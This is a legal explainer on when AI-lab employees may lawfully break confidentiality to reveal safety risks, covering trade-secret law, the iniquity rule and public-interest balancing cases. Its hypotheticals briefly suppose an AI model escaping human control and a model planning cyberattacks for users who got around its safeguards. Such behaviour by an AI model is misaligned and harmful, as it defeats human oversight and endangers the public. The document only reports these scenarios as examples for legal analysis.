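# When AI lab employees may lawfully break confidentiality to reveal safety risks

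## The duties an AI employee owes, and what a lawful breach means

Companies that develop advanced AI test their models before release, including many versions that the public never sees. The staff who do this work may find out that a model can help someone plan a cyberattack, or that a safety check failed, long before a regulator or a customer could. Almost all of them have a legal duty to their employer to keep such findings confidential. Courts and legislatures in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia have nonetheless allowed some whistleblowing, which means reporting wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to someone who might act on it. What the law allows depends on where the employee works, what they reveal and whom they tell.

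### Where the duty of silence comes from

An AI employee's duty to keep information confidential comes from a contract, trade-secret law and an equitable duty of confidence, which judges impose as a matter of fairness even if the employee signed nothing. These overlap, and an employer may sue on more than one at once.

The contract is usually a confidentiality agreement that the employee signs on joining. The terms of one became public in August 2025, when xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Li of copying secret files before leaving for a job at its rival OpenAI. These are only xAI's allegations, and the case is not about whistleblowing, but the quoted terms show how broad such an agreement can be. They cover "any and all confidential knowledge, data or information" belonging to xAI, along with any other non-public information that a competitor could use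 to xAI's disadvantage. The duty continues after employment ends. Employees may disclose information only if their work requires it or a company officer expressly authorises it.

Employees also agree in advance that any breach, even a threatened one, would cause xAI "immediate and irreparable injury", and that the company may seek an injunction, a court order forbidding the disclosure, without posting a bond. American courts normally require evidence of irreparable harm before they grant an injunction. The company could cite the employee's signed agreement as evidence, though a judge need not treat it as conclusive. An alarming test result is plainly "data", and the quoted definition does not distinguish valuable information from information that is merely embarrassing.

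Judges can also find a duty where nobody signed anything. The leading English case concerns a moped. For about three months in 1967 an inventor named Coco gave drawings and advice to a company that was thinking of manufacturing his design. The company then broke off the talks and brought out a moped of its own, using a piston he had designed. The two sides had never concluded a contract. Megarry (1969), in *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd*, held that a claim for breach of confidence outside contract normally needs three elements:

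- The information must have "the necessary quality of confidence about it", which common knowledge lacks.
- The recipient must have received it in circumstances that carry an obligation of confidence.
- The recipient must have used it without authority, to the detriment of the person who communicated it.

To decide whether the circumstances carried an obligation of confidence, Megarry asked whether any reasonable person in the recipient's position would have realised that the information was given in confidence. An engineer who opens an internal report on a dangerous capability could hardly deny that this test is met. An outside tester probably couldn't deny it either, even if the lab had forgotten to ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement.

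Megarry left open whether the claimant must suffer a detriment. The answer might matter a good deal to a company whose only injury is embarrassment.

Megarry refused Coco an injunction. The evidence did not show how far Coco's ideas were new to the moped trade, and Megarry accepted the company's promise to set aside five shillings an engine until the trial. He suggested that in commerce the duty might only be a duty not to use the information without paying for it. That view suits a dispute between manufacturers better than an employee's disclosure to a regulator or a newspaper, where there is no royalty to calculate and nobody can make the information secret again. An employer who learns that such a disclosure is planned will want an injunction.

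The House of Lords, the UK Supreme Court, and courts in Australia and Canada have endorsed this test, according to the law firm Farrer & Co's *Information Matters*. None of the test's elements depends on whether the public ought to know the secret, so an employee who wants to make that argument has to look for an exception.

Trade-secret law covers less information than an agreement like xAI's. The federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), includes nearly every form of business, scientific or technical information, but only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because people who could profit from it do not know it. An employee who discloses such information without consent, knowing of a duty to keep it secret, has misappropriated it, and the owner need not show that the employee made any money. Facts that an employee has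 merely memorised may also be trade secrets under the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in California and other western states.

How much of a lab's safety work meets the definition is debatable. xAI asserts that trade secrets protect nearly everything it develops, from training data and know-how to model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), which urges Congress to pass such protections, argues that a company's safety processes might count if they give it an edge over competitors, but that the result of a process, such as a finding of substantial risk, may not. That seems a fair reading of the definition, since knowing that another company's model failed a test does not help a rival build a better one. The company could reply that a rival could use the news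 to win customers.

Trade-secret theft can also be a crime. The U.S. Code's *Theft of trade secrets* (2023) allows up to ten years in prison for someone who knowingly takes or passes on a secret, intending someone other than the owner to profit and knowing that the owner will be harmed. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that in August 2026 a federal judge upheld the theft conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who took the company's AI secrets, but acquitted him of espionage. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

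### A defence and protection from retaliation

An employee's breach of confidence can be lawful in two senses, which people often confuse. The employee has a defence if the law excuses the disclosure, so that the employer could not win an injunction or damages (money to make good its loss). The employee has protection from retaliation if the law forbids the employer to dismiss or otherwise harm them because of the disclosure. Whistleblower statutes mainly concern retaliation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines whistleblower protections as safeguards against it, and Wilson and colleagues class them as employment law.

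Suppose an engineer at an American lab suspects her company of breaking the law. She gives a state official a document containing trade secrets, in confidence and solely to report the suspected violation. The U.S. Code makes her immune from liability for that disclosure under any federal or state trade-secret law. If the company then fires her, the immunity doesn't help her, because it covers only trade-secret claims and doesn't itself forbid dismissal. To get her job back, or compensation for losing it, she needs another law that makes the firing unlawful.

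Conversely, a whistleblower statute might forbid the company to fire her for the report but still let it sue her over how she got the document. The same federal provision expressly excludes "the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means" from its protection. If she had used a colleague's password to reach files she had no right to see, the company could sue her for that, even if her report was well-founded.

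The employer's remedies also differ in timing. An injunction is most useful to an employer before the secret is out, and damages come only afterwards, usually after long litigation. The company can dismiss an employee at any point, on suspicion alone and at very little cost.

### Jobs and shares

Most American employees work at will, which means either side may end the job at any time, for any reason or none, unless a particular law forbids the reason. A lab therefore does not have to prove a breach of confidence to dismiss a whistleblower. To challenge the dismissal, the employee has to find a law that forbids firing someone for that reason. In the United Kingdom, Australia and most of the European Union, employers generally need a fair reason to dismiss, though new staff may have to wait before they gain that protection.

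American courts have softened the rule somewhat. Wilson and colleagues count 44 states with a public-policy exception, which bars employers from firing someone for a disclosure in the public interest. But courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statute that the employer violated, which makes the exception hard to use for anyone worried about a danger that no statute mentions. Private companies build most of the large models, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observes that private-sector workers tend to have weaker whistleblower protections than public employees.

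Retaliation can also take less visible forms than dismissal. In an anonymous survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, one AI employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels. Another believed that going to the government would have breached their confidentiality agreements. The paper doesn't report how many employees share these views. Still, an employee who believes that an agreement forbids a report will probably not make it, even if a court would have found it lawful.

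Employees may also lose stock. AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares or share options, which normally vest (become the employee's own) in stages over several years. People who lose their jobs usually lose whatever has not yet vested. Vested shares should be safe, but if the company is not listed on a stock exchange, the employee may need its help to sell them. xAI says that it arranged for buyers to take more than $4.7 million of Li's shares in June 2025 and a further $2.2 million the next month, when Li had been there for about seventeen months. Li was among the company's first twenty or so engineers, so these sums are hardly typical, but they give an idea of what a falling-out with a fast-growing lab can cost. A company that arranges such sales can presumably leave someone out of the next one. Until an outcry in 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign sweeping promises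 of silence or lose even their vested equity (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*).

Bullock and Arnold add that the threat of a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement may be enough to keep people quiet, even if a court would eventually refuse to enforce the agreement. An employee deciding whether to speak has to consider that they might spend two years in litigation before winning.

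### Four disclosures

California's AI law SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Four employees of a hypothetical frontier developer each know something the public does not.

Example A is a researcher's test result showing that an internal model, which only the company's own staff can use, would give strong help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company has not told anyone outside about the test.

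In example B, a company has had a serious safety incident. The law requires the company to report it to the state, but the deadline has passed and the company has not done so. An engineer has read the internal messages about it.

In Example C, the company has published a safety framework, a document in which it promises to run certain tests on its models and describes what it will do about bad results. An employee who worked on the latest release knows that the company skipped some of those tests.

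In example D, a researcher expects the next model to escape human control. The researcher bases this on how earlier models behaved and on a professional judgement that some colleagues do not share. Nothing has happened, and the company has broken no law.

A confidentiality agreement as broad as xAI's would cover all four cases, but trade-secret law would treat them differently. The bare facts in B and C give a competitor almost nothing to copy. In A, the conclusion fits in a sentence, but the full report might contain test methods that the company could fairly call valuable, as well as details that could help someone make a weapon. The researcher in D may be unable to explain the fear without describing how the company plans to train its next model, which is about as clear a trade secret as a lab has.

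C resembles a hypothetical case from Bullock and Arnold. In theirs, the company did run its tests, and found that users who got around the model's safeguards could have it plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. It released the model with flimsy protections and publicly misdescribed the results. Bullock and Arnold still thought it highly uncertain that the company had broken the law, and they doubted that an employee would have any remedy if the company fired them for confidentially telling a government agency. Their account of California law is out of date, because they wrote in June 2025, before the state enacted SB 53, but their example still shows how alarming conduct can be without being clearly illegal.

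### What should end the duty

The oldest view is that only wrongdoing releases an employee from a promise of silence, because nobody can owe a duty to hide a crime or a fraud. This view supports disclosure by the engineer in B but not by the researcher in D. Another view is that courts should weigh the public interest in a disclosure against the interest in keeping the confidence. A judge could then excuse an employee even if no one had broken the law, but the employee would have to disclose before knowing how the court would rule.

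Many reformers would rather have legislators settle the matter beforehand, in statutes that list the dangers employees may report and who may receive the reports. Wilson and colleagues, for example, would protect reports to government about significant risks to the public but keep the ban on revealing trade secrets publicly. Some people in the industry think employees should be free to warn the public too, and in 2024 thirteen current and former staff of AI companies signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn". Their opponents want disclosure to stay in approved channels, such as a company's own reporting line or a government office that can keep the information confidential, because a public warning about a dangerous capability also reaches the people most likely to misuse it.

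## The view that only wrongdoing ends the duty of confidence

Lawyers call this view the iniquity rule, after an old word for serious wrongdoing. The rule began in England in the 1850s, and Australian federal judges still defend a narrow version of it.

### The clerk and the laundry manager

The rule comes from *Gartside v Outram*, an English case of 1856. A firm asked the court to stop a former sales clerk from disclosing its dealings. As the Federal Court of Australia's *Crown Resorts Limited v Zantran Pty Limited* (2020) recounts, the clerk had no written confidentiality clause, so the firm relied on a duty that courts imply into that kind of employment. He answered that the firm did business fraudulently, and he put formal questions to it about its practices. Vice-Chancellor Wood ruled that the questions were relevant and that the firm had to answer them. The ruling was preliminary, and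 Wood did not have to decide whether the clerk's allegation of fraud was true.

Wood accepted that a clerk must normally keep an employer's transactions secret. But he said that "there is no confidence as to the disclosure of iniquity", and that an employer cannot make someone "the confidant of a crime or a fraud" and then hold them to silence. Koomen (2012), in *Breach of Confidence and the Public Interest Defence*, a review of English and Australian cases up to the early 1990s, explains that if courts enforced promises to conceal wrongdoing, wrongdoers could buy the silence of the people best placed to stop them or bring them to justice. Wood also approved an argument from an older Irish case, that everyone has a duty to reveal designs formed "contrary to the laws of the society, to destroy the public welfare". Koomen reads this as two conditions, a breach of the law and a harm to the public,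 so a lawful plan that endangers the public meets only one of them.

Wood's wording has an awkward consequence, because if no confidence ever existed, the employee may tell anybody, including a competitor who pays for the information. Koomen objects that an employee could then sell a trade secret because the product broke a minor trading rule.

More than a century later, the English Court of Appeal widened the exception in *Initial Services Ltd. v. Putterill and Another* (Denning, Salmon and Winn, 1967). A laundry company's sales manager had resigned, taken confidential documents with him and given them to a newspaper. He alleged that laundries had agreed to keep prices up, that his employer had not registered the agreement as a 1956 statute required, and that a company circular was misleading. The company argued that the exception covered only crime and fraud and asked the court to throw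 out his defence without a trial, but the court refused.

Lord Denning said that the exception extended to "crimes, frauds and misdeeds", whether already committed or only planned, so long as the public interest justified the disclosure. He did not define a misdeed. Koomen notes that the circular apparently broke no law, so Denning seems to have thought that misleading the public might be a misdeed in itself. He believed the employee should normally tell someone with "a proper interest to receive the information", though some misdeeds might justify going to the press. The manager, like the clerk, had won only a preliminary ruling that his defence was arguable.

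English judges soon extended the exception beyond wrongdoing. Denning said in a later case that iniquity was only one example of a "just cause or excuse" for breaking a confidence, and in *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984) the Court of Appeal allowed a disclosure even though the company had done nothing wrong.

### Why some judges stopped at wrongdoing

The first argument for limiting the exception to wrongdoing is predictability. An employee who wants to know whether the company is committing a crime can ask a lawyer before speaking, and the company knows how far a promise of silence protects it when it shows an engineer a confidential file. If the exception depends on how a judge weighs the public interest, neither knows whether a disclosure is lawful until the judge rules, and an appeal court may then disagree. Koomen counted eleven English confidence cases that went to appeal, and the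 higher court overturned the decision in seven.

Judges divided in the same way over *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of former MI5 officer Peter Wright. In New South Wales, Kirby P held that the public interest justified publishing the parts that were still secret. In London, according to Koomen, every Law Lord but one refused to consider seriously that Wright's disclosures might have been in the public interest, although he alleged crimes by members of MI5.

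Another argument for the narrow rule is that how dangerous a model must be before the public should hear about it is a policy question, better suited to legislatures than to judges. William Gummow, an Australian judge who became the rule's best-known defender, quoted with approval a barrister's description of the English approach as "an invitation to judicial idiosyncrasy". A legislature can take evidence from many sides and change its mind later, whereas a judge hears two parties, usually in a hurry, and must decide on whatever evidence they bring.

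Another argument for this view is that employees may misjudge the danger. Koomen discusses an English case in which a psychiatrist sent the authorities a confidential report on a patient who had killed five people. The Court of Appeal approved, partly because the fear of danger rested on sound professional judgement. Koomen replies that a reasonable professional may still be wrong or have incomplete data, and that others in the same profession may disagree. The worry is greater in a company where several hundred people can see the same test result. If one employee's alarm were enough to justify disclosure, the most alarmed would decide for everyone, and nobody could undo the disclosure.

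Koomen adds that companies may stop collecting some kinds of data if they fear the results will reach the media. An AI developer could react by testing less, or by letting fewer staff see the results. This is a real drawback, but mainly of disclosure to the press. A confidential report to a regulator gives a company much less reason to stop testing, unless it wants to keep the results from the regulator.

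### The Australian test

In November 1983 officers of the Australian Secret Intelligence Service staged a mock hostage rescue at the Sheraton Hotel in Melbourne. NZPA-AAP's *A.S.I.S. names decision for full Court* called it a "bungled raid". The police suspected the officers of crimes and asked for their names, which the government had promised in the officers' contracts to keep secret. In this case the employer wanted to disclose the names, and the employees went to court to prevent it.

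The High Court of Australia ruled against the officers in 1984. According to Australian Contract Law's *A v Hayden*, the promise was contrary to public policy in so far as it kept the names from a criminal investigation. Mason J reasoned that enforcing the criminal law could not depend on whether citizens were willing to profit from their silence. But he said courts should use "extreme reserve" before holding a contract void on such grounds, and should hold it void only when it is "incontestably and on any view inimical to the public interest". Chief Justice Gibbs thought that a trivial offence would not always justify disclosure.

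Gummow set out his own test in 1987, in *Corrs Pavey Whiting & Byrne v Collector of Customs*. He was dissenting, so the test did not decide the case. He rejected the English public-interest defence and thought that the clerk's case had a simpler explanation: no court would imply into an employment contract a duty to hide the employer's "gross bad faith to his customers". As for the duty that equity imposes without a contract, he accepted an exception no wider than this. Information loses its protection if:

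- Its subject is the existence, or the "real likelihood", of an iniquity.
- The iniquity is "a crime, civil wrong or serious misdeed of public importance".
- Someone is relying on the confidence to prevent disclosure to a third party who has "a real and direct interest in redressing" the wrong.

"Real likelihood" means that the employee need not prove the wrong beyond doubt, although a rumour would hardly be enough. The police can redress a fraud by prosecuting it, and a cheated customer can do so by suing, but a journalist can do neither, so the last requirement would rule out most leaks to the press. Koomen finds this requirement hard to reconcile with the idea that iniquitous information was never confidential, because the same fact would be confidential when told to one person but not when told to another.

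Gummow's test does not apply where the employer relies on a contract, as an AI company almost certainly would. He left those cases to the ordinary law of contract, under which a court decides whether the clause is valid, and to the defences that equity allows against an injunction.

The dissent has had more influence than most. In *Crown Resorts*, shareholders were suing a casino company over its business in China, where a court had sent sixteen of its employees to prison for gambling offences. To make the litigation more efficient, the trial judge released eighteen former employees from their duties of confidence so that they could talk to the shareholders' lawyers. In 2020 three judges of the Federal Court reversed the order. Chief Justice Allsop adopted Gummow's analysis and held that a court can decide that a confidentiality clause is void or unenforceable, but has no general power to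 suspend a valid one just because the balance of interests seems to favour disclosure.

Allsop did not think a written contract protects everything. In equity, a court may refuse an injunction to an employer with "unclean hands", meaning one whose own misconduct is directly connected with what it wants the court to protect. He also quoted an earlier judge's view that a contract to conceal "a widespread and serious fraud" would be void. Crown's clauses might have failed on a similar ground if they concealed systematic crime, but the shareholders had not argued the case that way.

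The Federal Court applied the test again in *Karas v LK Law Pty Ltd* (2023), a dispute between two lawyers who had built a practice together. One of them, Jason Karas, had secretly negotiated a merger between their Hong Kong office and another firm. When his former partner sued, using emails from the practice's server, Karas claimed that the emails were confidential. The court refused him an injunction because there was a good arguable case that he had deliberately broken his duty of loyalty, and the emails disclosed the breach. But two of the three judges added that negligence apparently would not count as iniquity, nor would misleading conduct that merely fell short of a statutory standard.

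Ending the duty of confidence only for iniquity is odd from a safety standpoint, because a lawyer's secret business deal counts as iniquity but the careless release of a dangerous product may not.

Other Australian judges have taken different positions. Kirby favoured the English defence, and several judges in New South Wales have preferred a two-step rule. The employee must first show wrongdoing, and even then the court weighs whether the public interest justifies disclosure, and to whom.

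### Whether hiding a danger is a misdeed

An employee who knows of a hidden danger, but of no broken law, would have to show that it counts as a "serious misdeed of public importance". There is some support for reading the phrase that way. Gummow listed misdeeds separately from crimes and civil wrongs, and "misdeed" would add nothing if it covered only unlawful conduct. In *Beloff v Pressdram* (1973), an English judge who was trying to confine the public-interest defence to grave misdeeds still included "matters medically dangerous to the public".

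Concealing a danger may also be wrongdoing even when the danger itself is not. In *Lion Laboratories*, staff had evidence that a breath-testing machine police used on drivers was inaccurate. Koomen suggests that if the manufacturer had kept promoting the machine as reliable while suppressing that evidence, the iniquity rule might have been enough to justify disclosure. By the same reasoning, a developer may do nothing wrong when it discovers that its model can help someone make a weapon, but does wrong if it then assures customers that the model cannot. That assurance is deliberate, and the breach in *Karas* was serious enough because it was deliberate.

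Other precedents, though, weigh against disclosure. In the 1970s Distillers, which had sold the drug thalidomide in Britain, sued a newspaper over confidential documents. Talbot J held that negligence, even if the newspaper could prove it, was not the kind of wrong that excused disclosure. A few years later the House of Lords considered leaked papers showing that bad management was largely to blame for British Steel's losses, which the company had blamed on the unions. Lord Wilberforce would not call that misconduct. The judges in *Karas* suggested that misleading conduct that breaches a statute is not iniquity. If that is right, it is hard to see why lawful silence should count as iniquity.

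A company's silence is hard to call wrongdoing unless the company had a duty to speak. Koomen asks whether a manufacturer that commissions ten reports on a product's accuracy, and receives one bad one, may rely on the other nine or does wrong by withholding the tenth. AI developers run many tests, and some results will nearly always look bad. If withholding any one of them were wrongdoing, the promise of confidentiality would protect very little.

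Megarry, the judge in the moped case, once gave the example of an impending chemical disaster, unknown to the authorities, which had arisen "without misconduct". He thought an employee would have just cause to warn them, but this conclusion required a defence wider than the iniquity rule.

Gummow's requirement of an interest in redress creates a further problem, because there may be no official with the power to act if no law forbids the release of a dangerous model. A company that says nothing about a known danger is probably not guilty of a serious misdeed, but one that lies about it could well be. An employee arguing that a lie qualifies would still have to overcome the remark in *Karas*.

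### When the law is behind

The main objection to this view is that it makes an employee's freedom to speak depend on laws that legislators may have written before the danger existed. Salmon LJ recognised this problem in the laundry case, remarking that the iniquity of 1856 "may be too narrow or . . too wide for 1967", according to the summary in *Initial Services Ltd v Putterill*. Statutes are less likely to forbid a newer danger, and fewer people outside the company will know about it. Several American whistleblower statutes have the same gap, because they protect only reports of violations of law.

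Defenders of the rule reply that if a legislature makes the conduct unlawful, the exception will cover it without any change in the law of confidence. The laundry manager could defend himself by accusing his employer of failing to register a price agreement only because Parliament had required registration eleven years earlier. California's SB 53 similarly makes it unlawful for a frontier AI developer to fail to report a serious incident on time.

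Legislators cannot pass a law against a danger they have never heard of, and the employee with the secret may be the only person able to tell them. A statute can partly solve this by requiring companies to report whole classes of incident or test result, so that concealment is unlawful even when the particular danger is new. But someone has to foresee the class, and passing a statute can take years, while AI developers release new models every few months. An employee who discovers a danger in the meantime may resign or press the company to act, but on the strict view may not tell a regulator, even after resigning.

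## The view that courts should weigh the public interest

English judges now weigh the public interest in a particular disclosure against the public interest in people keeping confidences. A company can therefore lose even if it has broken no law, and an employee who reveals real misconduct can lose if the disclosure is too broad or goes to the wrong people.

### From wrongdoing to weighing

Lord Denning, who had widened the iniquity rule in the laundry case, went beyond it the following year in the Court of Appeal's *Fraser v Evans* (1968), calling iniquity only one example of a "just cause or excuse" for breaking a confidence. Maurice Fraser, a public-relations consultant, had written a report for the Greek government, and he obtained an injunction against the *Sunday Times* after a leaked copy reached it. Having read the report, Denning doubted that the newspaper had a just cause or excuse.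 But the court lifted the injunction because the Greek government owed Fraser no duty of confidence, although he owed one to it, so only the government could complain about the leak.

*Hubbard and Another v. Vosper and Another* (1972), decided by the Court of Appeal three years later, concerned *The Mind Benders*, Cyril Vosper's book attacking Scientology. The Church of Scientology obtained an injunction on the day the book came out. Denning accepted that it might contain confidential information but thought Vosper had a reasonable defence of public interest. His reason was that, if what Vosper wrote was true, it was right to expose "the dangers of this cult".

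By 1977 Denning was describing the court's task as a balancing of interests. In *Woodward v Hutchins*, a former press agent for Tom Jones and other pop singers was telling a newspaper what he knew about them. Denning thought that people who seek publicity cannot complain if an employee later corrects a false image. The same argument could apply to an AI company that advertises its caution when its staff know it is not cautious. But the case is a weak guide today because later judges have wanted a better reason for disclosure than the public's interest in knowing the truth.

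### The breath-testing machine

The closest precedent for a leaked product-safety document is the Court of Appeal's *Lion Laboratories Ltd. v. Evans and Others* (1984). The case involved the Lion Intoximeter 3000, a police breath-testing machine that came into use in May 1983 (*Lion Intoximeter*, 1984, in Hansard, the official record of Parliament).

Two former employees of the manufacturer gave the press four internal documents. These pointed to faults that could have led courts to wrongly convict a significant number of drivers, according to the case summary *Lion Laboratories Ltd v Evans*. The *Daily Express* ran reports about the machine. On 14 March 1984 a Home Office minister, Douglas Hurd, responded in Parliament that the machine checked its own calibration before and after each test, according to Hansard (1984). The company sued the two employees and the newspaper's publisher for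 breach of confidence and copyright, and obtained an injunction until trial. The appeal began five days after Hurd's statement.

Nobody disputed that the employees had taken confidential documents without permission. The company's lawyer argued that they had no defence because nobody had accused the company of serious misconduct. Griffiths LJ disagreed, seeing "no sensible reason why this defence should be limited" to wrongdoing. He thought judges had come to speak of iniquity only because most of the disclosures that deserved protection happened to expose disgraceful behaviour.

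Stephenson LJ was more cautious about the press. He said that much of what interests the public is no real concern of theirs, that newspapers have their own commercial reasons to publish, and that an informer should sometimes go to the police or another responsible body instead. He nevertheless agreed to lift the injunction, because the documents disclosed a risk that innocent people were being punished partly because of the machine. The newspaper did not have to prove that anyone had been wrongly convicted, and the employees' motives did not matter.

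The Home Office would have been the obvious body to tell, but its minister was publicly defending the machine, which probably made the newspaper a more reasonable choice. The decision is also limited, because the court allowed publication before trial but did not rule that the two employees would owe the company nothing afterwards.

An AI company's evaluations, which test what a model can do or how well its safeguards work, have much in common with the Lion documents. Staff write up the results for internal use, and a bad result may cast doubt on a product that the public relies on, even if the company has done nothing wrong. Example C, in which a company skipped tests that it had promised to run, fits the precedent best. Customers are already using the model, and revealing that the company skipped the tests would not help anyone build a weapon. The missing tests also bear directly on what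 Stephenson described as "how the plaintiffs regard and discharge their responsibility for it".

Example A, the test result about biological weapons, is harder. In 1984 publication was a partial remedy, because drivers who read the *Express* could challenge the machine's reading in court. Readers can do very little about an unreleased model that could help make a biological weapon, and a few might try to get hold of it. A regulator might be able to act, so the argument for telling one is much stronger than for telling a newspaper.

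The route to harm is also longer. A faulty reading could lead almost directly to a conviction, whereas an unreleased model can harm outsiders only if the company releases it or someone steals it, and someone then misuses it. Specialists may also disagree about whether a high score on a biology test means a model would help an attacker. A judge could still excuse the disclosure, since a biological attack would be far worse than some wrongful convictions, but *Lion Laboratories* would not settle the question.

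### The psychiatrist's prediction

The drivers' problem, if it existed, was already happening. The psychiatrist's case, *W v Egdell* (1989), decided by the Court of Appeal, is a better precedent for a danger that lies wholly in the future. The patient, W, had shot seven people, killing five, and had thrown home-made bombs from his car as he drove away. Doctors diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia, and a court ordered him detained indefinitely in a secure hospital. About ten years later, he hoped to move to a less secure unit as a step towards release. His solicitors hired a consultant psychiatrist, Dr Egdell, to write a report supporting the move.

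Egdell's report did not support the move. W had told him about a lifelong interest in making what he called fireworks, which were steel pipes packed with chemicals. Egdell thought the doctors treating W had missed the significance of this interest, and that W might be dangerous if it continued after his release. W withdrew his application, and his solicitors refused to pass the report on. Egdell sent it to the hospital's medical director anyway and pressed for the Home Office to have a copy. W sued him for breach of confidence and lost at trial and on appeal.

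W's lawyer argued that a risk had to be "real, immediate and serious" to justify disclosure, and that the risk W posed was not immediate because the Home Office had said it would not approve a transfer for about eighteen months and doctors would test W further before any release. Bingham LJ was not persuaded, because the later tests would not look into Egdell's particular concern and W's transfer seemed to be only a matter of time. He held that a psychiatrist who fears that officials will decide on the basis of inadequate information, with "a real risk of consequent danger to the public", may take reasonable steps to warn the responsible authorities.

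Other professionals disagreed with Egdell. The doctor in charge of W's treatment supported the transfer, and a psychologist had found no significant disturbance in W's personality. The court did not decide who was right about W. It was enough that Egdell was competent and honest, and that nobody had shown his opinions to be irrational.

Bingham insisted that the lawfulness of the disclosure depended on "what the court rules", not on what the doctor, Egdell, thought. He corrected the trial judge, who had come close to leaving the decision to Egdell. A court will give a professional's considered judgment the weight the court thinks it deserves. The recipient also mattered, and everyone agreed that Egdell could not lawfully have sold the report to a newspaper.

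This is encouraging for the researcher in example D, who expects the next model to escape human control and whose colleagues are not all convinced. But W had already killed five people, and no AI model has a comparable record of escaping control and killing. Egdell's regulator, the General Medical Council, had also published guidance on when a doctor may break a confidence. AI researchers have no equivalent body, so a judge would have less guidance in deciding whether a researcher's fear reflected sound professional judgment.

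The biggest difference is who could act on the warning. The Home Secretary and a tribunal had the power to keep W in hospital, and Egdell's report gave them information they needed for a decision they already expected to make. In Britain, no authority has to approve an AI model before its release. A researcher there could tell a government body, but that body might only be able to ask the company to wait.

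### The test since the Human Rights Act

The highest English authority for weighing the public interest is the House of Lords' decision in the *Spycatcher* case, *Attorney General v Observer Ltd and ors* (1990), also known as *Attorney General v Guardian (No 2)*. Lord Goff reasoned that the law protects confidences because the public benefits when people keep them, so a stronger public interest can outweigh that one. He thought this applied to every type of confidential information, which would include an AI company's.

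The Human Rights Act 1998 then brought the right to freedom of expression into English law, and judges had to decide how it affected the balance. They did so in a case about Prince Charles's journals of his foreign tours. In one, about the handover of Hong Kong, he compared Chinese officials to "appalling waxworks". Sarah Goodall, an employee in his private office, had promised confidentiality in her contract. Through a friend, she supplied copies of the journals to the *Mail on Sunday*, hoping it would buy them. The newspaper published extracts in 2005, and the Prince sued.

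In *Associated Newspapers Ltd and HRH The Prince of Wales* (2006), the Court of Appeal upheld the Prince's victory over the newspaper publisher. Before the Human Rights Act 1998, the judges said, only exceptional circumstances could override a duty of confidence. Courts now had to ask whether a restriction on free expression was "necessary in a democratic society" and proportionate, but the judges added that a democratic society also needs people to keep confidences. The test was whether it was "in the public interest that the duty of confidence should be breached", not just whether the information was a matter of public interest.

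They gave the example of a typist who sells a newspaper an advance copy of the budget speech. The speech matters to the public, but that doesn't justify leaking it. The same could be true of an AI company's plans for its next model. Many people would like to know what the model can do, but the company may have a good reason to keep quiet until the launch. An employee who wanted to reveal the plans would have to explain why the public needs to know now, and why it should learn this from someone who had promised to keep it confidential.

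### How much a signed promise weighs

Judges have disagreed about whether a signed confidentiality agreement should weigh more than an unwritten duty of confidence. The fullest discussion is in the Court of Appeal's *ABC & ors v TGM Ltd* (2018), usually known as *ABC v Telegraph*. Five employees had accused a senior executive of discreditable conduct. After taking independent legal advice, all five settled for substantial sums and promised confidentiality. The *Daily Telegraph* found out and wanted to publish.

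A High Court judge refused an injunction because he thought the public interest in publication outweighed confidentiality. The Court of Appeal granted one until trial, which two of the complainants also wanted. The court thought that much of the information had probably reached the newspaper in breach of confidence, and that the judge had ignored how confidentiality agreements help settle disputes. In its view, an express promise of confidentiality might well weigh more than an unwritten duty, depending on the facts, and a promise made to settle a legal claim was likely to weigh most of all. To carry that weight, the promise should have been made without improper pressure and, where appropriate, with independent advice, and the agreement should, where appropriate, allow the employee to report wrongdoing to the police or a regulator.

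An agreement that an engineer signs on joining an AI company ought to weigh less than the agreements in *ABC*, because it settles no dispute, the engineer probably did not take legal advice, and refusing to sign would usually mean losing the job offer. A severance agreement is closer to those in *ABC*, particularly if the departing employee had a lawyer and received a generous payment. But if the company threatened to take away shares that the employee had already earned, as OpenAI did until 2024, a court might call that improper pressure.

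The Court of Appeal also said that the public interest covers debate about standards of conduct in commercial life, including standards that do not yet exist in law. It approved an earlier judge's remark that the public interest extends to conduct that people can reasonably say ought to be improper. An employee with no breach of the law to report could therefore argue that releasing a dangerous model without adequate tests is conduct of that kind.

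### The private investigators

The most useful recent case on how judges weigh the public interest went against the people who disclosed. In 2014 FinCEN, the American agency that polices money laundering, accused FBME Bank of serious failings. The bank's owners hired two former Scotland Yard detectives to investigate the allegations. The engagement ended after a few months, with the investigation unfinished and the detectives' fees in dispute. The detectives then gave large quantities of the bank's documents to the Cypriot authorities and to FinCEN, and one of them talked to a reporter. They said they had found evidence of crime.

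The owners sued, and the High Court's *Saab v Dangate and others* (2019) went against the detectives. 7KBW's *Saab v Dangate Consulting Ltd & Ors [2019] EWHC 1558 (Comm)*, a note by the barristers' chambers that represented the owners, and Mayer Brown's *When is it permissible to breach confidentiality obligations in the public interest?* (2019) set out the judge's reasoning. Mrs Justice Cockerill considered:

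- **The strength of the duty.** An express promise adds weight where the information would be confidential anyway, because the courts then have an interest in upholding contracts as well as confidences. *ABC* had called this only arguable.
- **The recipient.** The authorities could have a proper interest in the information. The reporter did not, and neither did the lawyers whom the detectives had consulted.
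- **The evidence.** An honest but unreasonable belief was not enough, even for a report to an investigator.
- **The need to know.** FinCEN had already published the substance of the allegations, and the detectives had only added detail.
- **The use of the disclosure.** The bank was already in administration, so there was little left for the information to prevent. Nor did the defence cover misconduct that was over.
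- **The breadth of the disclosure.** The detectives had made a "document dump" instead of choosing what the authorities needed. Cockerill said that it would be "vanishingly rare" for anything so broad to be justified.

She thought there was "a real possibility" that the detectives could have justified part of the disclosure if they had been selective and taken advice. An AI engineer who copies an entire shared drive for a regulator, when three pages would have been enough, could lose a case that was otherwise quite good.

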